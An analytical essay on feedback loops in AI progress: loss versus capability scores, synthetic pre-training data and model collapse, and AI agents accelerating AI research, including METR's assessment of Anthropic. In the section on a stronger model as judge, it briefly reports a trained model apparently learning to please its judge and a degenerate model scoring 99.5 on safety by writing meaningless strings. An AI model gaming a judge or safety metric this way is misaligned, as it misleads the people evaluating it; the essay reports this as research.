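The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, although its base model was clearly better. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the minimum a finished model will be able to do, but not the maximum.

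Epoch AI's public index supports the ranking, with scores of 137 for GPT-4.5, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. The 90% intervals for o1 and o3 do not overlap. Anthropic tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at the settings available to the public. This makes comparisons between the companies less reliable but does not affect the contrast between o3 and GPT-4.5.

The comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and test-time compute, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason and o1 also writes far more tokens than GPT-4o when it takes a test. Much of o1's gain would disappear if it had to answer immediately, and GPT-4o would gain less from the same number of tokens because it never learned to use them. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet separates the two effects a little better, since neither model offered the long reasoning introduced with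 3.7. The 2.9-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 probably came from better post-training, and the 7.6-point gain from 3.6 to 3.7 probably came from both post-training and longer thinking.

It also can't show whether a better base model makes reasoning more valuable. Without reasoning, a better base added 10 points (GPT-4o to GPT-4.5), and reasoning added 22 points on the weaker base (GPT-4o to o3). Testing this would take a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's later training, which would score 159 if the gains add. A higher score would mean that the two strengthen each other, and a lower one that they partly overlap. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, according to Mowshowitz, but it came a year later and its training differed in many other ways, so it can't substitute for that model.

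### Why the index did not follow the loss

The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 did not produce an equally sharp rise in capability scores, which suggests that lower loss does not always carry through to finished models. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, to 0.761, and AECI rose by about 27 points, to 176.4. At the rate at which AECI rose as loss fell between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the fall in loss alone would have added 50 points, before any improvement in reasoning. A rate taken from one pair of models is unreliable, but the mismatch also appears in the trends. Cotra and Denain measured a break in the loss series in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, has one.

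In *Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies*, published on 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Both indices let models write as much as is useful, so better use of those tokens can raise scores even if the base model barely improves. If the hypothesis is right, the shares of progress that OpenAI's models drew from better base models and from better token use have changed over time. METR says such notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports and do not necessarily represent the view of the whole organisation.

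Suppose, as an invented example, that an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points come from better use of tokens and 2 from better base models. In 2026, 4 come from better use of tokens and 10 from better base models. The loss falls much faster in 2026 than in 2025, but the index rises at the same rate.

The hypothesis requires that gains from using tokens slowed at about the time the loss began to fall faster. That timing would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI returned to pre-training just as the easiest increases in reinforcement learning ran out. But the mismatch could also be explained by an error in the loss measurements, or by a delay before later training makes full use of a better base model.

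Some evidence from the earlier shift to reasoning models is consistent with METR's idea. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around that time on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks where extra tokens can help less because a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI's own explanation is that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of earlier data with which to detect a change in the trend.

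In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suggests that both changes could mark the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when its scores sped up, so something other than pre-training must have driven that change.

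A direct test of METR's hypothesis would be to run every OpenAI model since GPT-4 with a small, fixed output limit and again with a large one. If the hypothesis is right, only the scores with short outputs should turn upwards in 2026, as the loss turned downwards.

### Gains that add and gains that multiply

The formula for repeated attempts shows why pre-training and test-time compute can replace each other on one task and multiply each other's effects on another. The table uses invented success rates for a weaker and a stronger base model and assumes independent attempts with a perfect verifier.

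| Task | Weaker model, 1 attempt | Weaker model, 100 attempts | Stronger model, 1 attempt | Stronger model, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | nearly 100% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% | 63% |
| Beyond the weaker model | 0% | 0% | 1% | 63% |

On the easy task, extra attempts raise the weaker model's success rate by 50 points and the stronger model's by only 10, so a developer who uses them hardly needs the better model. On the hard task, the better model alone adds 0.9 points and the extra attempts alone add 9.4, but together they reach 63% rather than the 10.4% they would reach if the gains simply added. When success is rare, pass@k is roughly k times the chance of success on one attempt, so multiplying that chance also multiplies pass@k. On the last task, extra attempts don't help until pre-training or reinforcement learning has given the model some chance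 of solving the problem, as Snell and colleagues found on their hardest problems.

The terms of the joint law add on a logarithmic scale, so their effects on pass@k also multiply. An improvement in the base model that doubles the success rate with one attempt also doubles it with 20, as long as the rate with 20 was no higher than 50%. Roberts and colleagues assumed this multiplication when they chose the formula, but the formula's small prediction error suggests that the assumption fits their models reasonably well.

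Gains from training and inference can also multiply the quantity of work done. In an example from Epoch AI, a company can double its output by running twice as many copies of a model, or by spending twice as much on training, which makes each unit of inference twice as productive. If both effects hold together, doubling both budgets gives four times the output for twice the compute. This applies only to work that the company can divide among copies, and only within the limited range where training and inference compute can substitute for each other.

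An index such as the ECI can hide this multiplication. Epoch AI relates a model's score to its chance of success through an S-shaped curve, so adding points multiplies the odds of success. If one improvement doubles the odds on a task and another triples them, together they multiply the odds by six, but their gains on the index add. So even if the missing GPT-4.5 case scored exactly 159, a better base model and better reasoning would still multiply each other's effect on hard problems.

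For current models, the evidence that pre-training and test-time compute multiply each other's benefits is strongest in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, where a model can check its work and the problems are hard enough to leave room for improvement. In the AISI-led study, newer models kept improving at token budgets where older ones had levelled off, but the newer models differed in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the study can't separate the two effects. OpenAI's charts for o1 don't show how different kinds of compute interact, because each chart varies only one. As Epoch AI reads them, 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%, and 100 times the inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Measuring how much a better base model adds to the value of longer thinking would require giving several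 base models the same later training and testing each at several token budgets.

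## Model outputs as training data

Data is the flywheel's first feedback path, because developers train new models on text that existing models wrote, ideally after long reasoning. This method already makes the supply of human text go further. Where answers are easy to check, it can also teach a model to do quickly what it could previously do only slowly. But the flywheel can sustain itself only if better models write better training data for their successors, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

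### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the usual estimate of how much text is on the searchable web in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024). They based it on the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index and the average page length in Common Crawl, a public archive. Their median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can train on only 10% to 40% of web text without hurting the model, but that repeating the good part can have the same effect as having three to five times as much of it. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its effect, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives the same figure, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

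The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028, the median year in which Villalobos and colleagues expect demand to catch up with supply (range 2026 to 2032). *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a 2026 lecture by Nvidia researcher Tramel, still relies on this estimate and shows published models trained on up to about 40 trillion tokens, fairly close to the trend. New writing won't keep up with demand, because the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025).

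The date when text runs out also depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. A run with compute C and r tokens per parameter needs √(Cr/6) tokens, because C = 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly the compute at which text runs out in the 2024 projection, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 requires about 400 trillion tokens. A ratio of 240, well within the range of overtraining that Patel and Han describe, requires about 1,400 trillion. Runs between 2028 and 2030 could therefore need more than 1,000 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

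In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied how much repeating training data can help. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their finding that up to about four passes through the data (epochs) are almost as good as using new data, useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and all gains stop at about 40.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. If U unique tokens, repeated until the model has seen D tokens in all, work as well as U_eq fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth

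η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If four passes through 1 billion tokens work as well as one pass through 3.1 billion fresh tokens, the three repeat passes add as much as 2.1 billion fresh tokens would. The average value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one, η, is then 2.1 ÷ 3, or 0.7. In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. η fell to one half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is 5 or 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 240.

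Suppose a developer has 100 trillion good tokens and trains on them 14 times, for a total of 1,400 trillion. This is past the point where repeats are worth half as much as fresh text, so the model would learn as much as it would from fewer than 750 trillion fresh tokens. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from very small models. It may also be too high for mixture-of-experts models, which need the most text. Tramel reports that practitioners see these models' performance decline after about two epochs, partly because each part of the network is trained on only a share of the tokens.

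The number of times training text can usefully be repeated seems to rise with the size of the dataset and fall with the size of the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that bigger datasets tolerate more epochs. Chai and Xiong find that, with a fixed dataset, the best number of epochs falls from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Both results are consistent with Chai and Xiong's proposal that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. If they are right, a developer whose models grow faster than its supply of text will have to repeat that text less, even though larger models need more training data.

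### Learning from slow answers

The idea of training a model on its own best outputs predates the shortage of text. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber called it expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A neural network quickly suggests moves, and a slower search uses those suggestions to examine many continuations and choose a better move. The network then learns to predict the search's choice. The improved network guides the next search, so the search improves too. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same cycle to master Go, chess and shogi through self-play. The rules of each game determine the winner, so checking the result takes very little computation.

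In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to language models with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that led to the right answer, then repeats the process. When the model gets a question wrong, the developer gives it the answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The developer leaves the hint out of the training example, so the model can learn from questions it could not solve alone. Bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, however, and then becomes part of the training data.

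The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification in 2018 for tasks that nobody can easily check. In the amplification step, a person and several copies of a model divide a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. In the distillation step, a single model learns to give the combined answer directly. Copies of that model then help with harder questions. The method needs no answer key, but a mistake in one round can become training data for the next.

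All these methods use test-time compute to make lasting improvements to a model, but continued gains depend on the model also getting better at harder problems. Suppose a model solves some problems in 5% of attempts. Fifty attempts at each problem solve about 92% of them, and training on the correct solutions raises the single-attempt success rate to 60%. The model then has little left to learn from these problems. If the training also raises single-attempt success on a harder set from 0.1% to 1%, fifty attempts at each problem solve 39% of that set instead of 5%, which gives the developer plenty of new solutions for the next round of training. If success on the harder set stays at 0.1%, the next round has few new solutions to train on.

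### Where the outputs go back in

A developer can reuse a model's outputs in later reinforcement learning, in mid-training, or in the pre-training corpus. Reusing them in reinforcement learning is the quickest option. Microsoft AI did this when it used the successful rollouts from its failed run to start a new one. This method preserves skills the model has already learned but doesn't change the base model's pre-training.

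Mid-training comes between pre-training and reinforcement learning and uses a smaller, more selective body of text than pre-training. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to insert short passages of reasoning into ordinary web and mathematics text. They trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on this text. They then trained it to write its own reasoning before predicting the next passage, with a judge rewarding predictions that matched the original. The table shows average scores on five mathematics and science tests after the same final reinforcement learning.

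| Mid-training of Llama 3 8B | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 10.5 billion | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted reasoning | 10.5 billion | 34.8% |
| Text with inserted reasoning, then practice | 11 billion | 38.4% |

Tan and colleagues chose Llama 3 because it had not been through mid-training before. On Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, the inserted reasoning alone lowered the average on the same five tests from 59.0% to 42.9%. Practice then raised it to 59.5%, only half a point above the starting score. These tests came before any final reinforcement learning. Much of Llama's large gain may therefore have come from catching up with newer models, and a company already at the frontier could not gain in that way.

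Adding outputs to the pre-training corpus takes longest, because the developer has to train a new base model, but the benefit can grow in later stages. Tramel describes a 2025 experiment in which Syeda Nahida Akter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Making reasoning data a fifth of the mixture raised the model's average score on coding tests from 41% to 50%. After reinforcement learning, it scored 32% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 13% for the comparison model. This matches the earlier finding that reinforcement learning works best on tasks a base model can already solve some of the time.

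### Rewriting human text

Most model-written pre-training data comes from rewriting web pages, which takes much less compute than having a model reason through hard problems. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many ways of rewriting pages. For each, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half original and half rewritten, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. Training on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text, gave an average of 13.8. Turning pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions gave 15.3, and turning them into tables with a question and answer gave 14.8. Paraphrasing them in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.1, so new wording alone was not enough to improve on DCLM.

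Niklaus and colleagues then produced FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of GPU time. Its table version scored 17.2, 3.4 points above DCLM. Part of this gain may come from text that resembles the tests. In a detailed comparison, the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.7 points, which adds about 1.6 points to an average of 12 tests. Rewritten text did worse than DCLM on tests of everyday common sense.

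Variety in the generated text also mattered more than how closely the generating model followed the prompt. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for mathematics problems with solutions, the small model Qwen 3 1.7B wrote both every time, while the similarly sized SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. The researchers attribute this to repetition in Qwen's text. Of 1,000 Qwen outputs, 115 began with the same words, compared with 3 for SmolLM2's most common opening.

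When training text is scarce, rewriting it can help a model more than repeating it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text recommended under the Chinchilla ratio. A small generator rewrote this text, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing passages that the model in training had yet to learn. The resulting models performed as if they had 3.4 to 5.2 times as many useful tokens as repetition provides. The two larger models beat models trained on an equal amount of fresh text, although the generator had learned from a much larger collection.

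If these factors held at full scale, an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would grow to roughly 1,000 to 1,600 trillion, about enough for the 1,400-trillion-token run described above. But the largest collection in the experiment had 4 billion tokens, and a very large corpus already contains many different explanations of most common facts, so rewriting it may add less.

Compute is not the main obstacle to training on model outputs. By Tramel's calculation, generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a 6.3-trillion-token corpus takes 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, so generation adds about 15% to the training compute. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text. This assumes that the generator writes each page once without long reasoning. If it first wrote 50 tokens of reasoning for every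 token the developer kept, generation would take more than seven times as much compute as training in Tramel's example.

### A stronger model as editor and judge

Self-improving pre-training uses a finished model to help train a new one. Tan and colleagues split ordinary text into a beginning and a continuation of 128 tokens. The new model writes its own continuations, and the finished model, which is stronger, compares them with the original continuation or with its own rewrite of it. Training then makes the new model more likely to produce the best continuation and less likely to produce the worst. Early on, the stronger model usually rates the original or rewritten text highest, but it picks the new model's continuations more often as that model improves.

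The main experiments continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model for 2,000 steps, with the model generating 16 attempts at each continuation. These attempts totaled only one or two billion tokens, far fewer than a normal pre-training run uses. Judges preferred the improved model's text to the original model's in 86.3% of comparisons. In a version aimed at accuracy, the average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6.

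These comparisons probably overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-OSS-120B judged both the continuations during training and the final results. The model may have partly learned to produce text that this judge rates highly. The gains are smaller on standard tests with fixed answers, where the average score was 50.8 after training for quality, compared with 47.6 for the original model and 46.8 after ordinary further training.

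The judge was still essential. When Tan and colleagues trained the model on a single attempt of its own, without a judge, its text won only 2% of comparisons. The same model scored 99.5 on safety because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols, which contained nothing offensive.

The more important limitation for a flywheel is that the teacher was far larger than the student. A company training its best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so the teacher would have to be the same model with more test-time compute. A further experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to this by training models to judge answers they have just written. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems, with automatic checking in the final stage, also made it better at solving them, raising its scores on four tests by an average of 4.7 points.

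### Model collapse

Training on unjudged outputs can go wrong more gradually than in Tan's experiment. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data with its outputs. Rare material disappears first. Later generations produce increasingly similar text that bears little resemblance to the original data.

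Chance alone can cause this. Suppose that a fact appears in one passage in a million and that each generation of models writes a million passages to train the next. Even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first generation leaves the fact out, and no later generation can then recover it. The chance that the fact is lost within ten generations is about 84%.

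Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of each passage, and trained the next generation on those. Performance fell when later generations trained on none of the original text, but it fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained successive generations of small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when new outputs replaced the earlier stories, but stayed level or fell when the outputs were added to them. When the researchers enlarged each replacement set to match the size of the growing collection, loss still rose, but more slowly.

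Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why. Each generation adds error. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 + … and grow without limit. If the data accumulate, the i-th generation supplies only 1/i of the collection, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

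Later work qualifies the reply but does not overturn it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues that models trained on an accumulating mixture still do worse than models trained on real data alone. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result that the error stays within a limit, because a limit on error does not make outputs as good as real text. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data do not stop the decline, but that enough human data can prevent it. How much is enough remains an open question. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theory, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

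This seems to conflict with the experiments of Niklaus and colleagues, whose models improved with any share of rewritten text from 10% to 90% and did best between 60% and 80%. But their generator rewrote a different human-written page each time, so rare facts could survive, and the process ran for only one generation, while in the collapse experiments models repeatedly imitate earlier models. Even so, models trained on a single kind of rewritten text usually did worse when no original web pages were mixed in. With pages rewritten as tutorials, the average test score was 12.3 without original pages and 14.3 with them.

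Filtering alone does not remove the risk of model collapse. A perfect verifier can stabilise repeated training on model outputs, but *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that selecting outputs by narrow criteria steadily reduces their diversity. A company that kept only programs that pass their tests would have correct programs, but could lose unusual approaches that help with harder problems.

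### Pre-training scale and the supply of checkable problems

In 2025, sceptics objected that nobody had shown the cycle working at the scale of pre-training. They also argued that problems with checkable answers were scarce. Developers could roughly match o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on benchmarks after training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems, so the improvement might be a one-time gain from a small supply of such problems.

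Companies have since shown that model-written text works in large pre-training runs. Tramel lists Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic, and puts the synthetic data behind Qwen3 in the trillions of tokens. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, found that training once on ten different rewritings was at least as good as training ten times on one. But most of this text repackages what people had already written. The objection about scale therefore no longer holds for rewriting, but it still largely applies to a cycle in which models solve new problems and developers train the next base model on the solutions.

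The shortage of problems also looks less severe than it did. Microsoft AI has about 400,000 verified programming environments and artificial tasks. But one correct 50,000-token solution to each would add up to only 20 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 40-trillion-token corpus. A hundred solutions to each would make up 5%, though many would be nearly the same.

Model outputs can help even as a small share of the training data. Tramel reports that Nvidia generated 9 million science and mathematics questions with reasoned answers, and that making them 4% to 8% of the training mixture improved results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Nvidia had a model write a question from each passage of scientific text, then answer it without seeing the passage. This method produces far more material than collecting problems with known answers, but it provides no reliable check on each answer.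 Developers can therefore get around the shortage of checkable problems mainly by accepting more errors.

### Measuring the loop gain

To measure the loop gain of this path, a company could train two successors with the same compute, human text and training methods. An older model would write the synthetic data for one, and a newer model would write it for the other, using equal compute. The loop gain is the difference in capability between the successors divided by the difference between the writers. If the writers scored 150 and 160 on the ECI and their successors scored 166 and 170, the loop gain would be 0.4. The training methods are the same for both successors because a model may also help by inventing better methods, which belongs to the research path.

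In the closest public experiment, Niklaus and colleagues used models of different sizes to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, then trained other models on those problems. The table shows the trained models' average test scores.

| Size of the trained model | Writer: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
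| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

A model with 1 billion parameters was clearly better at rewriting training data than one with 270 million, but scaling up from 1 billion by as much as 27 times brought no consistent improvement. Once the rewriting model is competent, improving it further adds almost nothing, so the loop gain for this kind of rewriting is close to zero. Rewriting can still provide a one-time improvement that carries over to every later model.

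The result should be different for reasoning, because a model cannot write a correct solution to a problem it cannot solve. Greater ability may also make a model a better judge. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, replacing a specially trained 8-billion-parameter judge with GPT-OSS-120B raised the student's average on standard tests from 49.6 to 51.1. The two judges differed in more than ability, so this is only weak evidence that the loop gain is above zero, and one replacement cannot show whether it would stay above zero.

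Yu and Xiong ran repeated rounds, which are more informative. They kept updating their generator to write about what the model in training had not yet learned, and the gains stopped after three rounds. Their text and model size were fixed, so the cycle could extract only a limited amount. An AI company would also have new problems and larger models, but it would have to hold those inputs constant to measure how much of its progress came from the cycle. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 can't be used to measure this, because they don't show how much of each model's training data earlier models wrote.

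## AI systems doing AI research

A model can also help build its successor by improving the training methods instead of the training data. A laboratory uses inference compute to run research agents, which help find methods that get more out of every later FLOP of pre-training and inference. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, the same chips can train a better model or run twice as many agents. By late 2026 agents were clearly speeding up research at the leading laboratories. Whether this cycle can sustain itself depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find and how much compute researchers need to test them.

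### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of AI. Until June 2026, the company's coding agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

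Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's compute had grown a great deal over the same period. Agents mostly wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

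In an interview reported by The Decoder, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that AI now codes experiments in a weekend, work that used to take him a week. But he says he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

### The condition for self-sustaining progress

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, better methods let the same chips do more research. But finding those methods uses up the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). If efficiency doubled 13 times while those inputs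 doubled 10 times, r would be 1.3.

The table covers three doublings of cumulative effort, starting from one unit. The first doubling takes 12 months. For simplicity, the agents benefit from better methods only at the end of each doubling.

| Round | Effort needed | Efficiency at start, r = 0.7 | Months, r = 0.7 | Efficiency at start, r = 1.3 | Months, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
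| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 14.8 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| End | | 4.3 | 45 in total | 14.9 | 30 in total |

The second round needs twice as much effort as the first. With r = 0.7, the agents work 1.6 times as fast by then, so the round takes longer. With r = 1.3, they work 2.5 times as fast and finish sooner. In general, each round takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

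Under these assumptions, r is the loop gain of the research path. With r = 0.7, progress slows but doesn't stop, and an outside contribution that doubles efficiency once eventually leads to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, doublings in total. With r above 1, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible, so r must fall at some point as methods approach whatever limits exist.

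### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on research acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

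METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

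The scores of public models alone also fit a simpler explanation, a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out, but they do not rule out a jump combined with faster progress afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well.

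METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times, since if progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. People still direct the work, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

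Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a major cause, and that another favours a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic redacted.

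The benchmark data reasonably support a large acceleration, but readers have to take the 80% figure mostly on trust. An earlier report shows how much a redaction can hide. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version said the speedup had plausibly passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

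### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress, as Cotra explains. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If methods supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

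The table applies this reasoning to several possible speed-ups in labour, with experiment compute growing at its old rate.

| Speed-up in research labour | Speed-up in better methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2–1.3× |
| 4× | 2.0× | 1.5–1.7× |
| 9× | 3.0× | 2.0–2.3× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2–2.6× |

On this model, the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI requires a labour speed-up of about four- to sixfold. Sustaining that acceleration requires a larger speed-up, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra suggests that the necessary speed-up may now be about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

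Earlier estimates were lower. In spring 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gave a productivity gain of about four times, based on staff reports. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt discusses one interpretation of that number, which is that Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up AI and every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. He considered a gain of that size very unlikely. Employees may be reporting how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI, without accounting for the tasks they still do themselves.

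In a 2026 survey by METR, participants said AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, partly because people may use AI for extra work that is less important. Participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR has tentative reasons to think these answers are too high, and its own staff gave lower ones. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found evidence that people can perform worse with AI help than without it.

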